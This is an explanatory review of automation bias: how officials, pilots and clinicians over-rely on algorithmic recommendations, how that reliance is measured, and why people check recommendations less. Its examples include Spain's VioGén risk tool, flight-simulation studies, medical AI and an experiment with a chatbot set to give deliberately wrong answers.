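# Automation bias when officials rely on algorithmic recommendations, and what it means for humanitarian decisions in war

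## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, so that a person misses or discounts evidence against it. Much of the early research concerned aviation. The bias now matters to government too, because judges, caseworkers, police officers and soldiers increasingly see a computer's recommendation before they decide, and rules on such systems often depend on the human catching the computer's mistakes.

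Spanish police routinely use VioGén, a system that estimates how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. It takes the answers to 35 questions, on matters such as the intensity of the abuse and the man's access to weapons, and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a woman named Lina went to the police in Benalmádena, in southern Spain, in January 2025 because her ex-partner had been threatening her. VioGén rated her risk as medium, which meant a police follow-up within 30 days. A high rating would have meant one within a week. A court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her ex-partner.

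The rating alone doesn't show whether the police weighed it against what Lina had told them or simply accepted it. Researchers who study automation bias try to distinguish between the two.

VioGén is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision which a human formally makes. Fernando Miró, whose university research centre is helping to update it, says in El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) that the government's one red line for the work is that an algorithm cannot decide on its own. By contrast, a speed camera that issues a fine before any officer has looked at the photograph is fully automated. Nobody is in a position to over-rely on it, so its mistakes are attributable to the system and its designers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes how this distinction can blur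 when a decision formally belongs to a human but a machine directs it. If an official signs every recommendation without reading it, the decisions are in effect automated, even though the signature makes them look like human ones. This is tempting when there are many cases to assess, and Spanish police have carried out more than eight million VioGén assessments since 2007, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026).

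Similar software can inform wartime decisions about relief, aid eligibility and detention. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that some scholars fear officers who passively receive a system's output will stop exercising the judgement that compliance with IHL depends on. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias.

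### The errors and their opposites

Definitions of automation bias vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The European Union's AI Act describes a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This is looser, because relying on an accurate system is usually sensible and only over-reliance is a bias.

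Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, an officer files a woman's case as low risk because the system rated it that way, even though her statement describes an attempted strangling. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. This happens if software meant to flag men with earlier victims misses one, and the officer never checks the man's record because no flag appeared. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because there is often no recommendation on file to question.

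Algorithm aversion occurs when an official rejects correct automated advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats it and automation bias as opposing phenomena that both degrade decisions, the first through too little compliance and the second through too much. One person can show both. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. For example, a caseworker might accept every fraud warning about immigrant families and dismiss the same warning about families like her own, yet her average reliance could look moderate.

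Scrutiny should protect against all of this, and it has three parts. The official has to understand the recommendation, at least well enough to know what information went into it and what it predicts. She has to evaluate it by testing it against other evidence. She also has to be able to challenge it, which requires the authority and time to reject it. Any of these can fail without the others. For example, an officer may see exactly why a score is wrong but let it stand because an override (a decision that departs from the recommendation) means an hour of paperwork. A final decision does not directly show whether the official understood the recommendation, evaluated it or was able to challenge it, which complicates measurement.

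Most measurement starts from a simple table that sets the quality of the advice against the response.

| | Official follows the advice | Official rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Wrongful rejection (algorithm aversion, if the advice deserved to be followed) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error (or omission error, if the "advice" was silence) | Correct rejection |

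Kahn and colleagues score their experiment with military cadets this way, and label the lower-left cell "automation bias". But if an officer follows a wrong rating when nothing in the file hints at trouble, she has made an error, and it is hard to say she relied on the system too much. Kahn and colleagues therefore count only the trials in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. Researchers can rarely do the same with records of real decisions.

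### Why a 95% adherence rate proves little

The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation. The commonly cited rate for VioGén is 95%. The BBC attributes it to a 2014 study, and officials gave about the same number to the New York Times, whose investigation The Star republished in Malaysia as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Spanish police are trained to overrule the system when the evidence calls for it, so critics read the number as a sign that officers have handed the decision over. They may be right, but it helps to compare three hypothetical offices, each making 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

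| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Adherence | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 950 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0 |
| Office B | 760 | 40 | 190 | 10 | 95% | 230 |
| Office C | 900 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 100 |

Office A has a good system, and its staff reject every wrong recommendation and accept every right one. Office B has a mediocre system, right in 800 cases, and its staff reject one recommendation in twenty, roughly at random. Office C has the same system as Office A, but its staff overrule it only when it is right. All three offices have the same figure in the adherence column, so that column alone cannot distinguish them.

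Adherence also counts cases in which the official would have reached the same conclusion without the system. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that by late 2024 VioGén classed about 85% of the women in its active cases as facing little risk of another attack. An officer who assumed little risk in every case, without looking at the system's assessment, would have matched that broad classification about 85% of the time.

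A better measure than the adherence rate counts only cases where the person and the system initially disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. The agreement fraction, another name for the adherence rate, is the number of decisions that match the system's divided by the total number of decisions. The switch fraction is the number of decisions a person changed to agree with the system divided by the number on which they initially disagreed. Suppose officials would have reached the system's answer unaided in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 95% of their final decisions match it. If they never abandon an initial agreement, they gave way in 50 of the 100 remaining cases, a switch fraction of 50%. If they would have agreed unaided in only 500 cases, the same 95% would mean they gave way in 450 of the other 500, a switch fraction of 90%. Neither measure takes account of whether the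 advice was correct, an objection Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

Outcome data are of limited use for measuring automation bias. Among women whom VioGén had rated low risk, 14% later reported further harm, and in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had ratings of negligible or low (both figures from The Star's 2024 reprint). These figures are serious evidence about the tool, but they reveal much less about how officers used it. A low rating does not rule out further harm, the review covered only cases that ended in a death, and police protection itself changes what happens next. Most importantly, the figures don't show how many files held evidence that should have led an officer to raise the rating. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers on how police use the tool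 in making decisions.

### Three benchmarks

Judging whether reliance is excessive requires a baseline, and researchers use three: what the person would have done unaided, what the person does with the same advice from a human, and how much reliance the system's accuracy warrants. The same behaviour can be excessive by one baseline but not by another.

In an invented example, an official decides 100 benefit claims with a system's recommendations. She would get 60 right alone, while the system gets 80 right. They agree on 60 claims, of which both get 50 right and 10 wrong. On the 40 where they disagree, the system is right 30 times and she is right 10 times. She follows the system in every disagreement, so she decides 80 claims correctly.

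Some studies compare the joint result with the human's unaided performance, an approach that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls outcome-oriented. By that test the system helped her, since she went from 60 to 80. But a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) draws on, proposed counting the cases in which wrong output overturns an initially correct judgement. She made that error in all 10 cases where it was possible.

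More recent work splits the result in two. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a pair of measures for this:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person began wrong and the system was right, and gives the share in which the person switched. The official scores 30 out of 30.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person began right and the system was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm. She scores 0 out of 10.

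These measures exclude the 10 claims that she and the system both got wrong, because the advice changed nothing in those cases. Under the two-by-two table, she would have 20 commission errors.

These measures require knowing what a person thought before seeing the advice, so most experiments ask for a judgement, then show the advice, then allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Participants have already done some thinking and committed to an answer when the advice appears, whereas in many offices the score is on the screen from the start. These experiments may well understate how much people rely on a system at work.

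**The same advice from a human.** The researcher gives all participants the same advice but tells some that it comes from an algorithm and others that it comes from a human analyst. If the official in our example would have deferred just as often to a senior colleague, this comparison shows no automation bias, because she defers to advice in general and not to software in particular. This is the right comparison for an agency that is considering replacing human advisers with software, but it doesn't show that anyone is checking the advice. The official abandons the same 10 good judgements whoever advises her, and, unlike a single bad adviser, a faulty system can repeat its mistake in every office that uses it.

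*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the system's recommendation when it differs from their own judgement. It compares this with the probability for an ideally rational decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's judgement and the recommendation, and follows either the judgement or the recommendation, whichever has the better expected result. A person over-relies on the system if their probability is higher than the rational decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower.

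Whether the official over-relied on the system depends on what is in the files. If nothing in them distinguishes the 10 claims where she was right from the 30 where the system was, giving way every time is the best available policy, and she did not over-rely. If each of the 10 files held a payslip that contradicted the system's income figure, and none of the other 30 did, a careful reader would have given way in 30 of the 40 disagreements and made 90 correct decisions. In that case she over-relied, because she gave way in 100% of the disagreements when only 75% warranted it.

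Guo and colleagues also separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. Suppose a colleague with the same 100 claims and payslips follows the system in 30 of the 40 cases where they disagree, but accepts 6 wrong recommendations and rejects 6 right ones. Her level of reliance is perfect, yet she makes 78 correct decisions, two fewer than the official who never checked anything. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the system less would not fix it.

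The warranted level of reliance depends on the stakes as well as accuracy, so they measure losses in payoffs rather than counts of errors. An officer who considers a missed attack twenty times worse than an unnecessary patrol should send the patrol whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 21, if the patrol would prevent it. She could make a serious mistake by following a "low risk" rating that is right nine times in ten.

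The same official's behaviour therefore counts as automation bias if a study measures correct judgements overturned, but not if it compares reliance on the algorithm with reliance on a human adviser. If the study compares actual reliance with warranted reliance, the result depends on a payslip. Much of the apparent disagreement in the evidence comes from these differences in measurement. Studies also differ in their tasks and participants, but a finding that officials do or do not show automation bias means little unless the reader knows which comparison produced it.

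The measures also differ in whether they require a known right answer. Researchers need one to count overturned correct judgements or calculate warranted reliance. An experimenter can build a right answer into the task, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that law often has none, because the outcome of a legal procedure can be tested only by another legal procedure. They add that a single decision will rarely prove bias, and that courts will probably have to rely on experts who examine evidence of working conditions, such as time stamps that show how long a reviewer spent on each case. Comparing responses to human and algorithmic advice does not require a right answer, which makes this method attractive for research on public administration, but a difference in deference does not show which source deserved more of it.

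## Why people check recommendations less

An official who approves a wrong recommendation without opening the file may have stopped paying attention. She may also have decided that opening it isn't worth her time, or that she would get into trouble if she wrongly overruled the system. The reason matters because a reminder that the software makes mistakes might help an official who has misjudged its accuracy, but it will do little for one who knows its error rate and knows somebody else bears the consequences of its errors.

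### A simple model of checking

It helps to start with an official who has no bias at all, and who checks a recommendation only when she expects to gain from it. She checks when

r × d × L > c

where r is the error rate she believes the system has, d is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L is the loss she herself suffers from a missed error, and c is what a check costs her. The left-hand side is the loss she can expect one check to save her.

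All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose she measures everything in minutes of her own time. A check takes 10 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and a missed error leads to 500 minutes of complaints, corrections and meetings. Checking is worthwhile if r is above 10 / (0.6 × 500), or about 3.3%. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases with an older tool, a more accurate newer one, and the newer one after conditions change.

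| | Error rate she believes | Actual error rate | Saving she expects per check | Does she check? | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool | 10% | 10% | 30 minutes | Yes | 40 of 100 |
| Newer tool | 2% | 2% | 6 minutes | No | 20 of 20 |
| Newer tool, new conditions | 2% | 10% | 6 minutes | No | 100 of 100 |

The newer tool lets through half as many errors as the older one even though nobody checks it, so less checking isn't necessarily a problem. If she checked all 1,000 of its recommendations, she would spend 10,000 minutes to catch 12 errors, which would save 6,000 minutes.

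The problem arises in the last row. For example, a tool might have learned to assess claims from people with regular wages before the office receives many claims from people with irregular earnings. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a medical version, in which a usually reliable system is given an unfamiliar kind of image and predicts a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives.

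The official may take a long time to discover the change, because she learns about the tool's errors mainly by checking. She will hear about some errors through complaints, but not when the claimant doesn't appeal. An official who follows the formula checks too little, because it includes what a check saves on the case at hand but not what she learns about the tool. If she checked 50 of the 1,000 cases, it would take her 500 minutes, and she could expect to find 3 errors under the new conditions, compared with 0.6 under the old ones.

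### Attention and anchoring

In the model, officials also decide whether to check a recommendation, but many recommendations probably go unchecked without anyone making that decision. When a system works well for months, an official who looks closely at its output finds no mistakes. Other tasks compete for her attention and reward it more. She still glances at the output but takes in less of it, and when the system does make a mistake, she doesn't notice.

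Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this complacency. They had usually treated it separately from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both. Their paper, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. The account predicts that people will miss more errors after the system has performed well for a long time, as simulator experiments have found, and when they have other work to do. Unlike the checking formula, it also predicts that an official may miss contrary evidence that is already in front of her and takes almost no effort to read.

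*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants, cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A caseworker could just as easily tick a box to confirm that she has reviewed a file without taking in what it says. The half-hour limit shouldn't be applied to her, though, because reading a varied pile of files is quite unlike watching a dial.

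*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) provides more direct evidence by analysing a simulated prescribing task. The researchers asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe a list of medicines for each of several fictional patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference, and the researchers had told them that the alert software could be wrong. In scenarios where students opened the reference at all, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alert software. The share was 18.2% when the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and 26.6% when it missed that medicine and flagged a harmless one.

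Among the students who opened the right reference page for a medicine that the software had wrongly flagged, 45.9% still acted on the alert, although the page contradicted it. The paper compares this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere. In the model's terms, d for these false alarms was only about 0.54, even though the reference was easy to open.

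Anchoring, the tendency of the first answer people see to pull their own estimates towards it, could explain the same result. A police officer who starts with a woman's statement has to judge how dangerous the man is, but one who first sees a rating of "medium" starts from that rating, looks for reasons to change it, and stops when it seems acceptable. Confirmation bias can make this worse, because the officer gives too much weight to evidence that supports the answer he already has in mind.

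Anchoring and complacency predict different things. If anchoring is the cause, a wrong rating should influence even an officer who has plenty of time, no other work and every document open. The order of events should matter a lot, and an officer who records his own rating before seeing the system's rating should be less swayed by it. A colleague's opinion should also work as an anchor, so anchoring alone gives no reason to expect officers to defer more to software than to people.

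### The cost of checking

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias even when people had only one task. They typically found it where people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and where verifying the automation's answer was complex. The prevailing view in human factors research had been that the bias occurred only when people had competing tasks. Lyell and Coiera suggest that it depends on the mental load of the decision. Their evidence is limited because few of the studies reported whether errors differed significantly from those in a control condition without automation.

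An official can check at a glance whether a system has copied an address correctly. Checking its prediction that a man is unlikely to attack again requires reading his history, perhaps phoning people who know him, and weighing conflicting evidence. The model predicts that officials will check less in the second case, because c is higher and d is probably lower.

The prescribing results don't fit this neatly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which reported the main findings of the same experiment, found that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected the number of automation bias errors. Students were also about as likely to open the relevant reference when they had eight medicines to prescribe as when they had three. But they spent a smaller share of their time on references with eight medicines (19.5%) than with three (33.6%). Going by the median task times, that is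 very roughly a minute of reading in both cases. It looks as though the students did a more or less fixed amount of checking, so each medicine on the longer lists got less.

Another analysis of the experiment found that students who missed dangerous medicines had experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught them. If overload had caused the errors, one would expect the opposite. A plausible explanation is that these students had a lighter load because they did less of the work.

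*Transparent systems, opaque results* suggests why task difficulty has such inconsistent effects. People who find a task hard may lean on an aid more, even when they would do better alone. Two researchers it cites compare this to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". But aids also make more mistakes on hard tasks, and people trust an aid less when its mistakes are obvious. In the model, difficulty raises c and lowers d, which discourages checking, but it may also raise r, which encourages it. The result depends on whether the official can see the mistakes. She can easily spot a false alarm about a claimant she knows well, but she may never find out that a prediction about a stranger was wrong.

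Other features of the work can also discourage checking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that Heudel and colleagues found automation bias particularly pronounced in ambiguous cases, with rare conditions, under time pressure, and with interfaces that encourage people to accept the output by default. Under time pressure, the minutes spent checking have to be taken from something else. An interface also makes acceptance the easier choice if it lets an official accept with one click but requires a written reason for anything else.

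Ease of use may also distort what people believe about a tool. The same paper describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the AI, the clinicians felt more confident and reported less mental effort, even when they had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. If officials react similarly, r could fall just because the work feels easier.

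### Shared responsibility and fear of blame

Agencies often respond to unreliable software by adding another reviewer. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the other invented numbers stay the same. A caseworker working alone expects a check to save her 15 minutes, so she checks. She misses 20 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 cases. The agency then asks a supervisor to check every case as well. The caseworker assumes that the supervisor will catch 60% of errors, so her own check matters only for the other 40%. Her expected saving drops to 6 minutes, so she stops checking. If the supervisor makes the same assumption about her, neither of them checks and all 50 errors get through.

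This is diffused responsibility. In this version, both people estimate the software's error rate correctly but are wrong about each other. Responsibility can also diffuse when people expect to share the loss. If five people sign a decision and each expects a fifth of the blame, L falls from 500 to 100 and the threshold for checking rises from 3.3% to 16.7%. Both versions predict that people will check more when one named person is responsible and knows that nobody else will look. They also predict that extra signatures may not help much, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. Officials may even feel that the software shares responsibility for the decision.

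Fear of blame works at a later point, after the official has found something wrong. Let p be the probability she now gives to the recommendation being mistaken. If she follows it and it is mistaken, she loses L. If she overrides it and it was right, she loses B. She overrides when

p × L > (1 − p) × B

If an official loses as much by following a bad recommendation as by overriding a good one, she will override whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. But if she loses 500 minutes by following a bad recommendation, since she can say she followed the procedure, and 2,000 by overriding a good one, because the decision was hers alone, she will override only when she is more than 80% sure that the system is wrong. If she is 70% sure, she will let the recommendation stand, and the file won't show that she doubted it.

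Fear of this kind also reduces checking, because there is little point in looking for reasons to doubt a recommendation if she won't act on them. Only errors she would override count towards d.

If officials follow recommendations because they fear blame, their overrides should tend to go in one direction, which inattention alone wouldn't predict. An officer who lowers a risk rating shortly before an attack has far more to explain than one who raises a rating unnecessarily, so officers should be more willing to raise ratings than to lower them. Similarly, a judge who releases a defendant with a low risk score can point to the score if the defendant reoffends. But once a scandal has discredited a system, following it may be harder to defend than overriding it, and officials may start to reject even its good advice.

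### Deskilling

Everything so far assumes that the official could spot an error if she looked properly. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a system, gradually undermines this assumption. Bainbridge explains that control room operators' physical skills deteriorate without use, and that they find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing whether they were right, and classroom teaching without practice is no substitute. After years of monitoring an automated process, an experienced operator may therefore have become inexperienced. He usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, which is when he needs more skill than average.

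Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated systems of her time depended on the skills of operators who had once run the plants by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen in a benefits office. A caseworker who calculated claims herself for ten years may sense that a figure is too high before she knows why, but a recruit who has only approved the software's figures has much less experience to judge by. If so, oversight would work well at first and get worse as experienced staff leave, even if the software stayed the same, so an evaluation in the software's first year would miss the decline.

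Deskilling can also reinforce itself. If d, an official's chance of catching an error when she checks, falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile doubles to 6.7%. She then has no reason to check a tool with a 5% error rate, as she used to, so 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations pass where 20 did before. Without checking, she gets less practice, and d falls further.

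*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to flag growths during colonoscopies. When working without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some or all of the drop. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but looked less hard once they were used to a prompt.

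Some officials may never have been able to check recommendations. Bainbridge points out that if an organisation uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, it makes little sense to ask a human to judge whether the computer is right. She calls this "an impossible task", and thinks people can at most judge in general whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. An official can compare an income figure with a payslip, but can do little to verify that a man has a 12% chance of attacking someone next year. For predictions like this, d is low from the start, and practice won't raise it much.

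### Bias, sensible saving or bad incentives

The model helps to distinguish cases that look identical in the records. Under its original conditions, the newer tool has an error rate of 2%, which the official has estimated correctly. If the only loss from a missed error is 500 minutes of her time, she can reasonably save effort by not checking. Twenty errors pass, but checking would find 12 of them and take more time than it saved.

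When conditions change and the error rate rises to 10%, she loses 50,000 minutes to errors by not checking, compared with 30,000 for checking everything. Whether this is a bias depends on what she could have known. If her files were full of income figures that didn't add up and she still believed the rate was 2%, she was discounting contrary evidence, which is automation bias. If nothing showed her that the rate had changed, her belief was reasonable but out of date, and whoever was supposed to monitor the tool is mostly responsible. It would also be a bias if she knew the rate was 10% and meant to check, but didn't because her attention drifted or she anchored on the first figure she saw, since her own beliefs and interests favoured checking.

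Bad incentives can also lead an official to check too little. Suppose the error rate is again 2% and she estimates it correctly, but a wrong refusal leaves a family without rent money. The combined loss to the family and the official from a missed error is now equivalent to 10,000 minutes. A check takes 10 minutes and saves 120 on average, so she ought to check every case. She checks none, because only 500 of the 10,000 minutes fall on her. Teaching her about automation bias or showing her the software's accuracy statistics would achieve little, because she has made no mistake about the software.

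Checking can also burden other people. Checking 1,000 cases takes about 167 hours, and in an office with a long queue, other claimants wait while she does it. If each check sets those claimants back by the equivalent of 140 minutes, the total loss, including her own 10 minutes, is 150 minutes, which exceeds the 120 that the check saves. Not checking would then be the right choice for everyone taken together, though the office would have a strong case for hiring more staff.

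These causes can overlap. An official who loses nothing from errors has little reason to find out how common they are, so a bad incentive can lead to a false belief. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and they stress the role of attention. But instructions would also fail if people understood the risk and had no reason to act on it, so their failure can be ambiguous evidence. A better test changes one factor at a time. If officials check more after learning the true error rate, a false belief was at least part of the problem. Weak incentives are the explanation if officials check more only once a missed error has consequences for them.

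*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* comes fairly close to such a test. The students lost nothing if they harmed a fictional patient, so weak incentives could explain why 11 of the 120 never opened the drug reference in any scenario. But the students had just as little at stake without the alert software, so weak incentives can't easily explain why they spent less of their time on the reference when it was on.

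## Experiments with pilots, clinicians and users of AI assistants

An experimenter can decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong and make sure that participants can notice the errors. This makes experiments the best evidence that automation bias exists and that automation causes it. They are weaker evidence of how common it is in offices, because the experimenter also chooses how often the system fails, how long people use it and what consequences they face for a mistake.

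### Flight simulations

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants caught the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others.

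After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. The constant condition included both a good routine and a poor one, which suggests that steady performance lowers attention even when the performance isn't especially good. When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine was constant or variable. This fits the view that people become complacent only when they have competing tasks, though Lyell and Coiera later questioned that view.

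*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Over about 67 minutes, the aid stayed silent on 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6.

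Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%). Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one of them. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The report also puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but 59% is the figure that matches its other totals.)

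The published summary states that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said this gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average and students without it to 83.68, because the aid helped with the 88 events on which it was right.

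Overestimating the aid's accuracy can't easily explain these errors. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but the students put each figure at only about 82%. They therefore overestimated r in the checking model and still checked too little. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, as diffused responsibility would predict. But they answered the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been explaining to themselves why they had stopped looking.

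The unannounced events also seem to have been unusually easy. Students without the aid caught 97% of them but responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. The aided students missed things that almost anybody would have seen unaided. If an aid fails mainly on cases that people also find hard, people will miss many of them with or without it, and a comparison like this one will find a smaller effect.

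In a further experiment, Skitka's group tested whether a second person would reduce errors. They had 144 students work either alone or as a pilot and co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring. The students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six, and the second person made no significant difference to either. However, the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they could not give monitoring their full attention. In a parallel NASA simulation, two-person crews of real pilots also made these errors, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

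More recently, *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found a similar pattern when people had to detect conflicts between aircraft, as air traffic controllers do. Participants were more accurate with the aid than without it when it was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether at least one related finding replicates. Wickens coined the term "lumberjack effect" for the finding that automation works well in normal conditions but worsens performance when something unexpected happens. Skraaning and Jamieson criticised the idea after their study failed to find the effect. A later reply attributes their result to limitations in their method. The dispute concerns loss of control in complex systems more than the acceptance of a single wrong recommendation, so it does little to weaken Skitka's result.

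### Doctors and medical images

Most participants in these simulations were students with a few minutes of training, but automation bias also affects trained professionals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from software significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms at every level of experience. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the software. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. Perhaps experts are better at recognising a bad suggestion but also more accustomed to systems that rarely fail to signal a problem.

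*Stuck on Suggestions* tested 28 pathology experts on a routine task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with a prediction from a working AI model on the screen. Each time, they assessed half the images under a time limit. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

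In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% can't be compared directly with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because the 560 assessments include cases where this error was impossible, since the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone. If, hypothetically, a correct expert saw a wrong prediction in 100 of the 560 assessments, the error rate among those 100 would be 38%.

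Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists find these percentages hard to judge by eye, and somebody who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. A group that did the task twice without the AI would have shown how often this happens, but all the experts had the AI the second time.

The researchers also measured how far the prediction pulled the experts' estimates towards it. A common measure of this is

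weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. If she first estimates 28%, sees an AI prediction of 20% and settles on 24%, she scores 0.5. The researchers fitted a statistical model based on the same idea and found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did.

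They describe this as anchoring bias, but it may be good judgement. They say themselves that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. The AI also improved the experts' accuracy overall. If the true figure in the example is 27%, the expert who compromised at 24% has crossed the threshold and made an error. Compromising may still be her best policy over many images.

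Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had felt more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

### Cognitive surrender

A conversational AI can give a fluent answer with a reason, which may make an error harder to notice than a wrong number on a gauge. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments on what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning about the question. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool for part of the work but keep thinking.

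Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult or ignore an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the tempting wrong answer about half the time and the right answer otherwise, each with a short explanation.

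In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access got 71.0% right when the assistant was set up to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set up to give the wrong one. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people without access, and those who received more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

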